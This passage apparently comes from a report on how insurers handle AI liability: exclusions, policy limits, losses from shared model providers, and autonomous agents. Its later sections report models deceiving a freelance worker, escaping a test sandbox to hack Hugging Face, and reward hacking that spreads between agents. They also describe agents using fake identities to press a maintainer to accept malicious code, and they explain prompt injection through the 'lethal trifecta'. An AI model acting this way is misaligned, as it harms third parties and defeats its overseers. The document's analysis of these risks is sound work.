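The chemical plant case is harder to decide. Verisk's definition includes any trained system that can create "content or responses", according to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026). A lawyer could argue that an instruction to a valve is a response, although few engineers would describe process-control software as generative AI. Lyons expects a new generation of disputes over what the exclusions cover.

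Nobody has published a good measure of how widely insurers use generative AI exclusions. In July 2026 Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that insurers were filing more of them, but that their use might not be clear until policies came up for renewal. The next month *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that Verisk's exclusion was on thousands of policies by September. Without the total number of general liability policies, these counts don't show what share of the market has an exclusion.

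Insurers may exclude a risk even when they don't expect large losses from it. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole defective batch and lead to thousands of identical claims instead of one. An insurer with no loss history can't easily price that, even if it thinks the event unlikely. Insurers can also exclude a risk from one policy to charge for it in another. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects the exclusions to create "repurchase demand", according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and Munich Re would be one of the insurers selling that cover.

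Other firms' views also match their interests. *Ready or Not* stresses that general liability policies need specific AI exclusions, which would send more customers to Armilla. Marsh, a broker, has to explain policies to its clients. Its chief executive, John Doyle, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

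An exclusion is therefore good evidence that an insurer does not want to cover AI at the policy's current price, but weak evidence that it expects heavy losses. Leung and colleagues point out that other insurers will cover many of the excluded risks.

### The size of the limits

Armilla launched its dedicated AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised the maximum limit to $25 million in January 2026. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents and ties its cover to an audit, offers up to $50 million, according to Leung and colleagues.

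Some AI disputes involve much larger sums. S&P Global reports that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had pirated for training. That is 60 times Armilla's limit and 30 times AIUC's, though an insurer might well refuse to cover piracy anyway. Google faces a $110 million defamation suit over a false statement in its AI search summaries. But Armilla's $25 million limit would be ample for a small firm with one faulty chatbot.

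Jia and colleagues expected low limits, as in the early days of cyber insurance. A low limit protects an insurer's capital while it learns how large and how common claims will be. But the limit does not show how much the insurer expects to pay. For a policy with a $25 million limit, the expected cost is $250,000 a year if the annual chance of a claim that exhausts the limit is 1%, and $25,000 if the chance is 0.1%.

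An insurer can owe a large total even if each policy has a low limit. For example, 400 policies with $25 million limits would cost it $10 billion if all of them paid in full.

Premiums would reveal more. If an insurer charged $500,000 for a $25 million limit and planned to spend 60% of its premiums on claims, it would expect to pay $300,000 a year, or 1.2% of the limit. If it charged $2 million, it would expect to pay four times as much. The price of removing an AI exclusion from an ordinary policy would also indicate the losses an insurer expects. But these would only be expectations, and outsiders so far have nothing to check them against. Leung and colleagues found no published claims history for any of the AI products they studied.

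## Losses from many firms relying on the same AI provider

A policy limit caps what an insurer pays one customer, but it offers less protection when thousands claim at once. That could happen if they all depend on the same foundation model, directly or through products built on it, and the model goes offline or starts giving wrong answers. Lloyd's wrote in 2024 that losses from such failures would probably differ from those insurers expected. In 2026 Gallagher Re, Leung and colleagues, and Aon (as reported by Visavadia) all singled out failures at widely used providers as a risk.

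### One cause or a thousand

In a hypothetical example, an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. The expected total is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million. If the losses have separate causes, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about three claims, so the total is usually within about $3 million of the average. If all the losses share one cause, such as a fault in a model that every customer uses, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of $1 billion in claims.

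| | Separate causes | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Most years | $7–13 million | Nothing |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $19 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of 20 years without a claim | Practically zero | 82% |

Because the average is the same, an insurer that prices each policy on its own won't notice the difference. Its claims records may not reveal it either, because with one shared cause the insurer will probably go 20 years without a claim. This supports Lockton Re and Armilla's argument in *Ready or Not* that loss history is an unreliable guide to AI's systemic risk. Real portfolios fall between the two extremes, because customers use different models and a single fault would not cost them all the same amount.

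### Five kinds of failure

*AI Catastrophe Risk* (Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, 2026), a study for the modelling firm CyberCube, lists outages, flawed versions, poisoned data and withdrawn models among the failures that could hit many companies together. It leaves insurers to work out which of their own policies would pay, and provides a grid for doing so. According to *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026), the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM chose an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four loss scenarios in September 2026, but they also did not say which policy it would affect.

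The answers below are therefore inferences from what each kind of policy usually covers, and the examples are invented.

| Failure | Example | Policy most likely to pay | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | A travel agent's booking assistant is offline for two days | Cyber, if it covers interruptions at suppliers | The policy may pay only after a waiting period |
| Bad update | A new version misreads invoices for a week | The software supplier's errors and omissions policy, or a performance guarantee | The user may have no cover for its own losses |
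| Poisoned data or a break-in | An attacker alters a model so that it leaks customers' records | Cyber | Investigators may struggle to trace the leak to the model |
| Shared error | Thousands of accountants give clients the same wrong tax advice | Professional indemnity | AI exclusions, and disputes over what counts as one claim |
| Withdrawal | A court or government orders a model off the market | Perhaps none | Nobody has attacked the model and nothing has broken |

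An insurer could prepare for an outage at a shared AI provider by counting the cyber policies that cover it. An error shared by the firms using that provider is harder to prepare for because it could lead to claims on several kinds of policy that never mention AI. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) reports that RAND, a research institute, read insurers' filings in 2026 and found that most of the market had not declared a position on AI losses. An insurer that does not know whether its policies cover the error cannot calculate what it would owe.

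The studies disagree about how new this risk is. Laux and colleagues describe an outage at Anthropic or another model developer as a new version of a familiar cyber exposure, and think most dependence on AI providers fits within cyber insurance. They see the novel risks as coming from AI that gives bad information or makes bad decisions. An output error that affects many firms using the same provider belongs to both categories, which may explain part of the disagreement.

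### Gallagher Re's warning

In March 2026, Hill and Pocock argued that this risk is a concern in *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, written for Gallagher Re with MIT and Testudo, an agency that sells AI liability cover. The AI industry relies on a few foundation model providers, so a critical flaw in one popular model could lead to claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders at once, according to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*. An insurer worried about hurricanes can sell more policies inland, but it can't use distance or industry in the same way to limit its losses from a model that has customers everywhere.

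Gallagher Re advises reinsurers to measure their exposure to the dominant AI platforms and cap the total. In the invented example, a reinsurer might agree to cover all the insurer's claims from one model's failure, up to $100 million. The reinsurer would then know the most it could lose, but the insurer would still have to pay the remaining $900 million.

An insurer that pays a claim can often try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. But AI suppliers' standard contracts typically cap the supplier's liability at 12 months of fees and offer no warranty of performance, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026). If each of the 1,000 customers paid its supplier $60,000 a year, the insurer could recover at most $60 million of the $1 billion it paid in claims.

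The figures that the two outlets quote from the study concern lawsuits. More than 700 American suits related to generative AI were filed between 2020 and 2025, and the number grew 978% from 2021 to 2025. Filings rose 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. If those rates describe calendar years, there were roughly 30 suits in 2021 and 350 in 2025, so the 978% starts from a small base. About a third of the suits concerned patents, copyright or misuse of personal data. The growth in suits shows that AI liability is increasing, but it is not evidence of accumulation if each suit arises from a separate dispute. Neither outlet quotes an estimate of what a shared failure would cost.

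### Why insurers can't simply charge more

Leung and colleagues call dependence on a few foundation models the clearest new problem among the 55 threats they studied. They test it against their six conditions for insurability. A model failure is random, and customers don't cause it. Its probability can be partly assessed, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish records of past incidents. But losses are not independent, the worst-case loss has no limit, and customers would not accept a premium high enough to cover it.

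The point about the ceiling is doubtful, because an insurer can add up the limits on its own policies. In the example, it can't owe more than $1 billion. Leung and colleagues counted a policy limit as a ceiling when they assessed hallucination, but here they seem to mean the loss to the whole market, which grows as more firms adopt the same models.

The invented example supports their point about premiums. Suppose the insurer must be able to pay its 1-in-200-year loss, and investors want 6% a year on the capital it holds beyond its expected claims. If claims have separate causes, the insurer needs $9 million of capital, which costs $540 per policy. If they share one cause, it needs $990 million, which costs $59,400 per policy. Expected claims are $10,000 per policy in both cases, so the shared cause raises the price from about $10,500 to $69,400.

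Insurers cover hurricanes, which also hit many policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues think a model failure is different because it has no outside trigger, such as a named storm, and no obvious scale of severity. The missing scale is probably the more serious problem, because investors can agree to pay when wind speed passes a certain level, but there is no accepted measure of how badly a model has failed.

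Leung and colleagues compare six remedies, listed here in the order in which they expect them to develop.

| Remedy | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Promises by AI providers to cover some claims | Limits the cost of copyright and similar claims | Providers won't accept open-ended liability |
| A second AI supplier for each firm | Makes losses more independent | The backup must really be able to take over |
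| Insurers owned by their customers | Members keep small losses and buy cover for large ones | Works best if members use AI in similar ways |
| A pool shared among insurers | Spreads a large loss across the market | Hard to define who belongs |
| Catastrophe bonds | Investors lose their money if a defined event happens | No agreed measure of the event |
| A government guarantee | Covers losses too large for private capital | No disaster has yet created the political will |

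OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud all offer customers some protection against claims, although this is a contractual promise rather than insurance. Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing disclosed uncapped indemnities and warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Companies try to list every risk in such filings, so the warning is not a forecast. Still, an uncapped indemnity is worth less if every customer claims on it in the same week. Sellers also reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

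The missing measure matters for catastrophe bonds. A bond that paid out whenever a provider was offline for 12 hours would pay nothing after a week of wrong answers from a provider that stayed online, however much those answers cost the insurer.

Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses building up across many firms. They expect insurers to respond first by setting lower limits for failures at AI providers or by excluding them. Reinsurers could treat such a failure like a named storm and limit the total they pay for it, or exclude it and sell separate cover.

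### Whether different providers fail separately

An insurer can also spread its customers across providers. Suppose the 1,000 firms in the example are split equally among four providers, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a year. The average annual loss stays at $10 million, but the 1-in-200-year loss falls from $1 billion to $250 million. Under the same capital assumptions, the price per policy falls to about $24,400.

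Spreading exposure across AI providers works only if the providers fail independently. Zurich and the University of St. Gallen warn against assuming this, Rosanes reports, because losses can spread even where providers differ. Munich Re's researchers had already found that models make correlated errors, especially when their designs are similar. Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re says models may also become more alike when developers train them to do well on the same tests. He told Insurance Business that, without better tests, the market might treat a provider's size and brand as signs of safety. Insurers would then steer customers towards the few providers on which they already depend too heavily.

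### Guy Carpenter's case against a new single point of failure

In spring 2025, analysts from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and its parent company told a meeting of actuaries in Toronto that AI alone does not create the single points of failure that concern catastrophe modellers. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* gives the fullest account of their argument, and Guy Carpenter (2025) restated it that July.

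Rich McCauley, who advises the firm's clients on catastrophe models, gave two reasons: companies' use of AI did not give it a broad enough footprint, and losing it would not reduce their revenue enough. The modelling firms CyberCube and Cyence, which often disagree, shared this view. They expected AI to make existing kinds of attack more frequent, efficient and severe. Matthew Berninger, a cyber analyst at the parent company, said that an attacker who went from 10 attacks a week to 100 "could start to look like an aggregation", even though no single event had hit everyone.

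A hypothetical outage illustrates both reasons. Suppose 10% of the 1,000 policyholders depend on the failed model, and each loses $20,000 over two days without it. The total is $2 million, a fifth of the claims in an average year. If 60% depend on it and each loses $100,000, the total is $60 million, or six average years of claims. Both reasons for calm therefore depend on how many firms use the model and how heavily they rely on it, which can change quickly.

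The ease of replacing a model could strengthen the case that AI is not yet a systemic threat, although *Actuarial Review* does not say the analysts relied on this argument. A company that can send its requests to a second model should lose little from an outage at the first. Experts whom CyberCube and Munich Re surveyed in 2025 thought it impractical to switch cloud providers during an outage, according to TechIntelPro. Switching models may be easier because a company need not move all its data, but it would have to test the replacement beforehand. The same experts ranked language models second among their near-term concerns, behind devices connected to the internet, so agreement that AI was not yet a systemic threat may have been less widespread than McCauley's account suggests.

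Berninger accepted that there might be "some aggregation risk" from ChatGPT going down, and compared an outage to a shop closing when its customers need it. A company that downloads an open model such as Meta's Llama avoids that problem, but may bring a hidden bug into its own systems.

Berninger and colleagues had taken a different position in August 2024, calling the AI vendor "a single point of failure for all customers using their AI models". The two statements are compatible if "single point of failure" has a stricter meaning in catastrophe modelling. CyberCube uses the term only for shared technology whose failure could disrupt a large number of companies, so a vendor with few dependent customers would not qualify.

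Modelers left such failures out partly because they had found the losses to be small, and partly because the losses were hard to estimate. In November 2024 Guy Carpenter and CyberCube wrote that the risk of AI as a single point of failure was hard to quantify because the technology was complex, unpredictable and newly adopted, and because the damage would depend on how critical each system was to a business. CyberCube had added generative AI to its model of ordinary losses, but was still evaluating when a failure of AI itself would be large enough to include in its catastrophe model.

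### The argument after another year of adoption

CyberCube has since changed its emphasis. In April 2026 it said that the need to model AI failures explicitly would depend on how deeply companies built AI into critical functions, according to Artemis' *AI treated as force-multiplier for cyber losses. Introduces aggregation, correlation risks*. Later that year Laux and colleagues wrote that a handful of foundation models "now sit underneath thousands of organizations". They put failures in the AI supply chain in a separate category but did not estimate a loss.

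In its March 2026 update, Guy Carpenter accepted that AI may create new single points of failure, but still thought that interruptions would not necessarily cause a major accumulation of cyber claims.

McCauley's first reason, the narrow footprint, now looks weak. Insurance Business reported that 57% of executives in a 2026 survey by Munich Re and its subsidiary ERGO said their firms had adopted AI. The second reason is harder to test, because a firm can adopt AI without depending on it. For example, a firm that uses a chatbot to polish its emails counts as an adopter, but an outage would barely affect it.

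Laux and colleagues explain that an insurer can learn from an outside scan that a company uses Claude, but not what it uses Claude for. A questionnaire helps, though its answers soon go out of date. One question they suggest is whether AI works alongside staff or replaces them. This matters in an outage because a company that has kept its staff can go back to doing the work by hand.

A larger weakness in Guy Carpenter's reassuring view is that it judges the risk by revenue, which doesn't measure what firms could owe if an AI tool they share makes an error. An accountancy firm might manage for a week without its AI tool, yet owe clients millions because the tool had misread a tax rule all year. Revenue is a suitable test for outages, and Guy Carpenter's view of them was reasonable in 2025 and may still be right. But that view does little to rule out thousands of similar professional indemnity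 claims, and the analysts themselves warned of silent AI risks in that kind of insurance.

### What the outages of 2025 cost insurers

Insurance Business puts losses from the November 2025 outage at $5 billion to $15 billion, the largest figure for a recent technology failure. Munich Re cited the outage as evidence of the danger of relying on a few shared providers. Insurance Business did not name the provider or say how much of the loss was insured.

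The most likely candidate is Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites and had a major failure on 18 November 2025. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the failure to a change in database permissions and ruled out an attack. In *Cloudflare's Outage*, Forrester conservatively estimated the cost at more than $250 million for about three and a half hours, including losses that could exceed $170 million among merchants who sell through Shopify. If the two estimates describe the same event, even the low end of the larger one is about 20 times Forrester's $250 million. The difference could come from how each estimate treats losses among customers of Cloudflare's customers, or sales that shops made later in the day.

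Insurers probably paid only a small part of either sum. Cyber policies can cover accidental interruptions, as they did after the CrowdStrike failure of 2024. But they commonly pay only after a waiting period of several hours, so many would have paid nothing for an outage this short.

Better figures exist for an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) a month earlier. Two of its automated systems tried to update the same data at once, and the disruption lasted up to 12 hours, Actuarial Review reports. CyberCube estimated that the outage affected about 70,000 organisations and would cost insurers $38 million to $581 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025). That is about $540 to $8,300 per organisation. CyberCube expected the outage to add only a low to mid single-digit number of percentage points to cyber insurers' loss ratios.

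Neither event was a failure of an AI model, but both show that thousands of firms can lose a shared supplier at once without serious harm to insurers, at least if the supplier recovers within a day. Leung and colleagues say they would doubt their thesis if a meaningful failure at an AI provider caused widespread losses but little disruption to insurance. The AWS outage was nearly such a case for cloud services, though a model giving wrong answers for months would be a different kind of event.

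The Cloudflare outage also shows one way separate AI providers can fail together. Forrester lists ChatGPT among the affected services. A firm's backup chatbot would not have helped if it also depended on Cloudflare.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls that June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. One of them, Claude Fable 5, had been on general release for three days, and Anthropic brought it back on 1 July with new guard-rails. Laux and colleagues describe this as the first time the US government had directly forced a consumer AI model to shut down. They use it as their example of a failure in the AI supply chain, but give no figure for economic or insured losses.

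The losses were probably modest, because few companies can rebuild an important process around a new model in three days, and most of Fable 5's users could presumably return to whatever they had used the week before. The event shows that a government can remove a model from all its customers at once, but it is a poor guide to what losing a model would cost companies that already depend on it.

A standard policy would also probably not have paid. Cyber cover for interruptions usually requires an attack or a technical failure, and an insurer could argue that withdrawing a model under a lawful order is neither. Performance guarantees pay for a model's errors, so they would not cover a shutdown. An order against a model that firms had used for two years could cost them far more, because they would have built products around it and cut staff, and much of that loss might be uninsured.

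## How the studies treat failures by autonomous AI agents

When a shared model gives a wrong answer, a person can sometimes notice before acting on it. AI agents act on their own answers.

A criminal can use an agent to attack a company. A company's own agent can make an expensive mistake, such as paying the wrong supplier. An agent can also pursue a legitimate task by harmful means that nobody asked for, such as breaking into a customer's computer to collect an unpaid bill. Insurers' studies have covered this last problem least, although several examples came to light in 2026.

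### Agents as attackers' tools

Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026), a report on claims and threats, treats agents mainly as tools for attack and defence. Munich Re expects attackers' agents to plan multi-stage operations, learn from defenders' responses and need very little human input. Martin Kreuzer, a cyber risk manager at the company, told AFP that such systems can "even circumvent defensive mechanisms", according to The Star's *Munich Re* (2026). Defenders can use agents too, and Munich Re thinks some of the current discussion is hype.

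Munich Re's experts expect agents to make attacks more frequent rather than more severe in the near term. They think the extra claims could be for business interruption, incident response, lost data and extortion, with some liability claims over privacy and faulty technology. Munich Re does not estimate the size of the increase or the losses, or say how long the near term lasts.

Two attacks in 2026 mostly fit this forecast. In their study for CyberCube, Laux and colleagues describe a criminal who used AI tools to break into more than 600 FortiGate security devices in at least 55 countries in January and February. The criminal had little skill and relied on weak passwords, so AI mainly increased the number of victims. Even so, if the devices had belonged to 600 insured firms that each claimed $100,000, the campaign would have cost insurers $60 million.

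The other is the ransomware attack that Sysdig reported, in which the agent kept no copy of the decryption key. Artzt and deVadoss add in *Agentic AI and the law* that the agent claimed to have copied the victim's data elsewhere, but researchers found no evidence that it had. Losing the key can make an individual loss worse, because the victim can't limit the damage by paying.

### Mistakes by a company's own agent

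Most of the 65 scenarios in the Lloyd's Market Association's 2025 survey involve AI malfunctions, such as errors, breakdowns, discrimination or leaks of information. About ten involve people who use AI to do harm, such as thieves who fool a voice-recognition lock to steal fine art. The association also noted that courts might award much higher damages for an AI error than for a human one, which would raise the cost of all its general liability scenarios.

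Most of the systems in the list have a single job, such as steering a ship or inspecting containers. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business) explains that an agent can fail in more ways because it can operate software, read company data and move money. In November 2026 the broker Lockton warned that human safeguards become less effective when agents carry out transactions, and that insurers might have to underwrite and price such business differently (Snape, 2026, *AI agents are moving faster than human oversight*).

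A hypothetical accounts department shows why speed matters. A clerk makes 50 payments a day and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at a cost of £10,000 per error, so the expected loss is £500 a day. An agent with the same error rate makes 5,000 payments a day, so its expected loss is £50,000 a day. By the time a manager reviews the payments each evening, the agent will have made about five errors, while the clerk will usually have made none.

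Existing policies may cover some of these mistakes and not others. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that the insurer QBE still treats losses as part of a cyber policy if an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But some insurers may not consider an agent's costly decision a cyber event if the agent worked as designed. On that view, a cyber policy might pay if a retailer's agent wiped the stock database, but not if it sold the stock at a tenth of the proper price. Laux and colleagues also warn that a company may have no cover for its losses if its AI harms only the company itself.

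Some failures combine an attack with a design mistake. Leung and colleagues discuss the "lethal trifecta", an agent's combined ability to read private data, receive material from strangers and send messages out. A stranger can hide an instruction in an email, and the agent may obey it and send out the private data. Filters stop about 95% of known attacks of this kind, so about 50 in 1,000 attempts would still succeed. None of the 26 insurance products and exclusions that Leung and colleagues examined expressly covers or excludes this combination. They think companies should first remove one of the three abilities and insurers should check for the combination before offering cover.

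### Agents that choose harmful means

Lloyd's did not assess autonomy in its 2024 report because it had so little information about the risk. However, a footnote describes a safety test in which GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out software. The model contacted a freelance worker and convinced them that it had a vision disability, and the worker solved the puzzle. Lloyd's used this as an example of harmful content that a model without safety training could produce, but it is also an early example of a model using deception to finish a task.

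In April 2026, CyberCube came closer to describing overreach by an agent, with a brief example of a user who orders an agent to make $1 million and sets no limits. Laux and colleagues, writing later, had a real case to draw on. In July 2026, an OpenAI model in a test environment without internet access tried to cheat on a problem. It found previously unknown software flaws, reached other OpenAI computers and then a machine with internet access, and hacked into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to steal information that would help.

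Laux and colleagues class this break-in as an "automated decision failure", the same category as the Air Canada chatbot's mistake. They put the Sysdig ransomware case in a separate category for people or software that exploit others. In both cases an agent broke into a company, and the main difference is whether anybody wanted it to. That could determine whether insurance covers the agent's owner, though it matters little to the victim.

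AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of overreach. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

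Nobody had told the agent to deceive people. But AISI had given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking and, in some runs, misconfigured the task so that the permitted route seemed impossible. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere. The published counts imply that Mythos 5 overreached in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3%. Those rates come from one exercise under unusual conditions, so an insurer could not use them as an annual claims rate.

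The main studies cover the three kinds of failure very unevenly:

| Study | Attacker's agent | Company's agent makes a mistake | Agent overreaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's, 2024 | Covers AI as a tool for criminals and states | Mentions AI control of large systems in passing | Sets autonomy aside |
| Lloyd's Market Association, 2025 survey | About ten scenarios with people misusing AI | Most scenarios, though few involve agents | No scenario |
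| Munich Re, 2026 cyber report | Main concern | Covered only by implication | Not discussed |
| Laux and colleagues, 2026 | Own category | Own category | Includes a real case, filed under bad decisions |
| *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, 2026 | Discusses hacking ability | Main concern | Includes loss of control among extreme risks |

Swiss Re's 2024 scoring model had no category for agents, and none of the white papers Munich Re lists for its AI insurance business is about them.

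Lloyd's, Munich Re, Swiss Re and the brokers Aon, Howden and Willis do not appear to have published any estimate of insured losses from agents. Claims Journal reports that Aon has forecast that nearly 20% of cyber attacks will involve generative AI by 2027, including attacks in which AI only writes an email. Willis found that AI incidents rose by about 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers* (2026). Neither figure can be converted into a monetary loss, and both combine agents with other AI.

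### Who meant to do it, and was it an accident?

Suppose a wholesaler tells its AI agent to collect £200,000 from a shop by Friday. The agent guesses the finance manager's password, logs into the shop's accounts and approves the payment itself. Investigators and lost trade cost the shop £300,000, and it sues the wholesaler.

Liability policies usually exclude harm that the policyholder expected or intended. Nobody at the wholesaler wanted a break-in, so the firm has a good argument for cover. If an employee had done this, a court could ask what the employee meant to do and whether the employer was responsible. An AI agent is not a legal person, and it is unclear whose intention should count when the owner chose only the goal and the agent chose the method.

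Evidence about what the agent "believed" may not help. Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models reached the open internet during hacking tests, although the testers had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. A person who attacks a real company believing it is a training exercise has a different state of mind from a criminal, but the damage to the victim would be the same. AISI could not establish how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real.

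Insurers also need losses to happen by chance, which is one of the six conditions Leung and colleagues apply. A break-in may surprise the wholesaler completely and still be a predictable result of giving a persistent agent a hard target, internet access and no rule against guessing passwords. If an agent overreached in 21% of tasks under one set-up, an insurer would be wise to change the set-up before pricing the risk. The 2026 incidents also make it harder for later policyholders to say they had no warning.

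### Is it a cyber attack, and how many?

For the shop, this is an ordinary hack, since somebody else's software entered its accounts without permission. Its own cyber policy might well pay. The wholesaler's position is less clear because nobody broke into its systems.

Overreach inside a single company is harder still. Claims Journal gives the example of a firm that lets an agent into its network to fix security flaws. The agent exploits one of them, moves through the firm's systems and exposes sensitive data. Most cyber policies are written for a security event such as unauthorised access, but here there is no conventional hacker and the firm gave the agent its access. Karthik Ramakrishnan, chief executive of Armilla, thinks cyber policies will cover some losses from agents but sees cases like this as the difficult ones. Armilla sells separate AI cover, so it benefits if buyers doubt their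 cyber policies. But MSIG, QBE and Beazley, which sell cyber policies, were also reviewing their policy wording in August 2026.

Laux and colleagues think AI blurs the distinction in cyber policies between malicious and accidental acts. Munich Re divides its claims data in a similar way and records about three malicious events for every non-malicious one. An insurer could record the wholesaler's break-in as malicious because of what the agent did, or as non-malicious because no person meant any harm. If insurers choose differently, their records will not be comparable, and overreach by agents will be hard to find in either group.

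Once insurers agree that a policy covers a loss, they still have to decide how many claims it involves. AISI catalogued 19 actions in ten runs of one exercise, which it said came mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Suppose a policyholder's agent took 19 such actions, each cost a different victim £50,000, and the policyholder had to bear the first £50,000 of every claim. The insurer would pay nothing if these counted as 19 claims, but £900,000 if they counted as one claim for £950,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers consider stating in the contract what makes several losses count as one. The shared cause could be the instruction, the agent, the model or the flaw in the model, and each choice would give a different total.

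### Agents that copy one another

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that cheating can spread between agents that see one another's work. Insurers therefore may not be able to treat each agent's misconduct as a separate event, as they might with dishonest employees at different firms. In the 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking a rule. In one experiment with teams, 4% of agents cheated when the shared record held only honest work, and 94% cheated when it showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted.

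If two agents each cheat 4% of the time regardless of what the other does, both will cheat 0.16% of the time (0.04 × 0.04). If the second agent sees the first cheat successfully and then cheats 94% of the time, both will cheat about 3.8% of the time (0.04 × 0.94). Joint failure is then more than 20 times as likely, although the first agent cheats no more often than before. An insurer that treated the agents as independent would underestimate the chance of a large loss.

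Contact between agents can link their failures, as a shared model can. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. Such contact will mostly occur within one company, where it would increase a single policyholder's loss. It could also occur between companies if their agents use the same public code. In AISI's tests, one agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and later agents found and used them.

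The experiments do not closely resemble an insured loss. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem. The agents in the large networks all ran on one OpenAI model, so those results do not show whether cheating would spread between agents running on different providers' models. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

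Companies can also reduce the risk. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but the number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent and to two after a second warning. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But insurers should be careful about offering a discount for that choice, because in another study cited by Vaid, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

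### Who should pay for losses beyond human control?

Some researchers have proposed cover for catastrophes in which AI causes mass harm after people lose control of it, helps somebody make a biological weapon, or brings down critical infrastructure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the only large loss figure in this debate. It warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could wipe out several trillion dollars of GDP if it led to a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. It compares this to the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

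The $100 billion figure is an assumption about the economic damage from some kind of AI catastrophe. The report doesn't state how likely that damage is or what share would be insured, so the figure is of little use for estimating what insurers would pay for losses caused by agents. The report's lead publisher, AIUC, also sells insurance for AI agents. The contributors include staff of QBE and Aon, though not all contributors endorsed every claim.

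The proposals differ mainly in who would pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, as some governments already do for terrorism and nuclear accidents. AI developers would pay fees based on their risk, and the government would return the money to the industry for research on reducing that risk. Without such a scheme, a developer worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it. The public would bear the rest, and the developer would have had too little reason to prevent the damage.

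*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for compulsory insurance, limited to a few developers of the most advanced models and to specific catastrophic harms. The developers could form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own, as American nuclear operators did. Each member would then have a financial reason to watch the others. The government could instead make insurers cover the risk jointly, but that would probably raise premiums and reduce investment in preventing losses. Under the plan, a developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because the largest companies would then insure themselves.

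*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that extreme risks may need a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support, while ordinary insurers cover companies' everyday use of agents. It also suggests that ordinary cover could reach limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

The usual objection to insuring the largest losses is that they exceed private capital and nobody can price them. EconoFact reports that insurers often doubt they can cover large AI losses, partly because they lack reliable data, and that OpenAI could not buy as much cover as it might need for lawsuits. According to Leung and colleagues, Kevin Kalinich of Aon has argued that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company but could not readily price an AI provider's mistake that hit many customers together. Kalinich was talking about failures at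 shared providers, but the objection is stronger for loss of control, which has no claims history.

The argument about capital depends heavily on the size of the loss. Insurers paid about $108 billion for natural disasters in 2025, according to Munich Re, so the industry as a whole could cover a $100 billion AI loss, especially if only part of it were insured. The cyber insurance market, worth nearly $15 billion that year, would be far too small to cover it alone. A loss of several trillion dollars would need a government to cover it, and no scheme could compensate anyone for human extinction.

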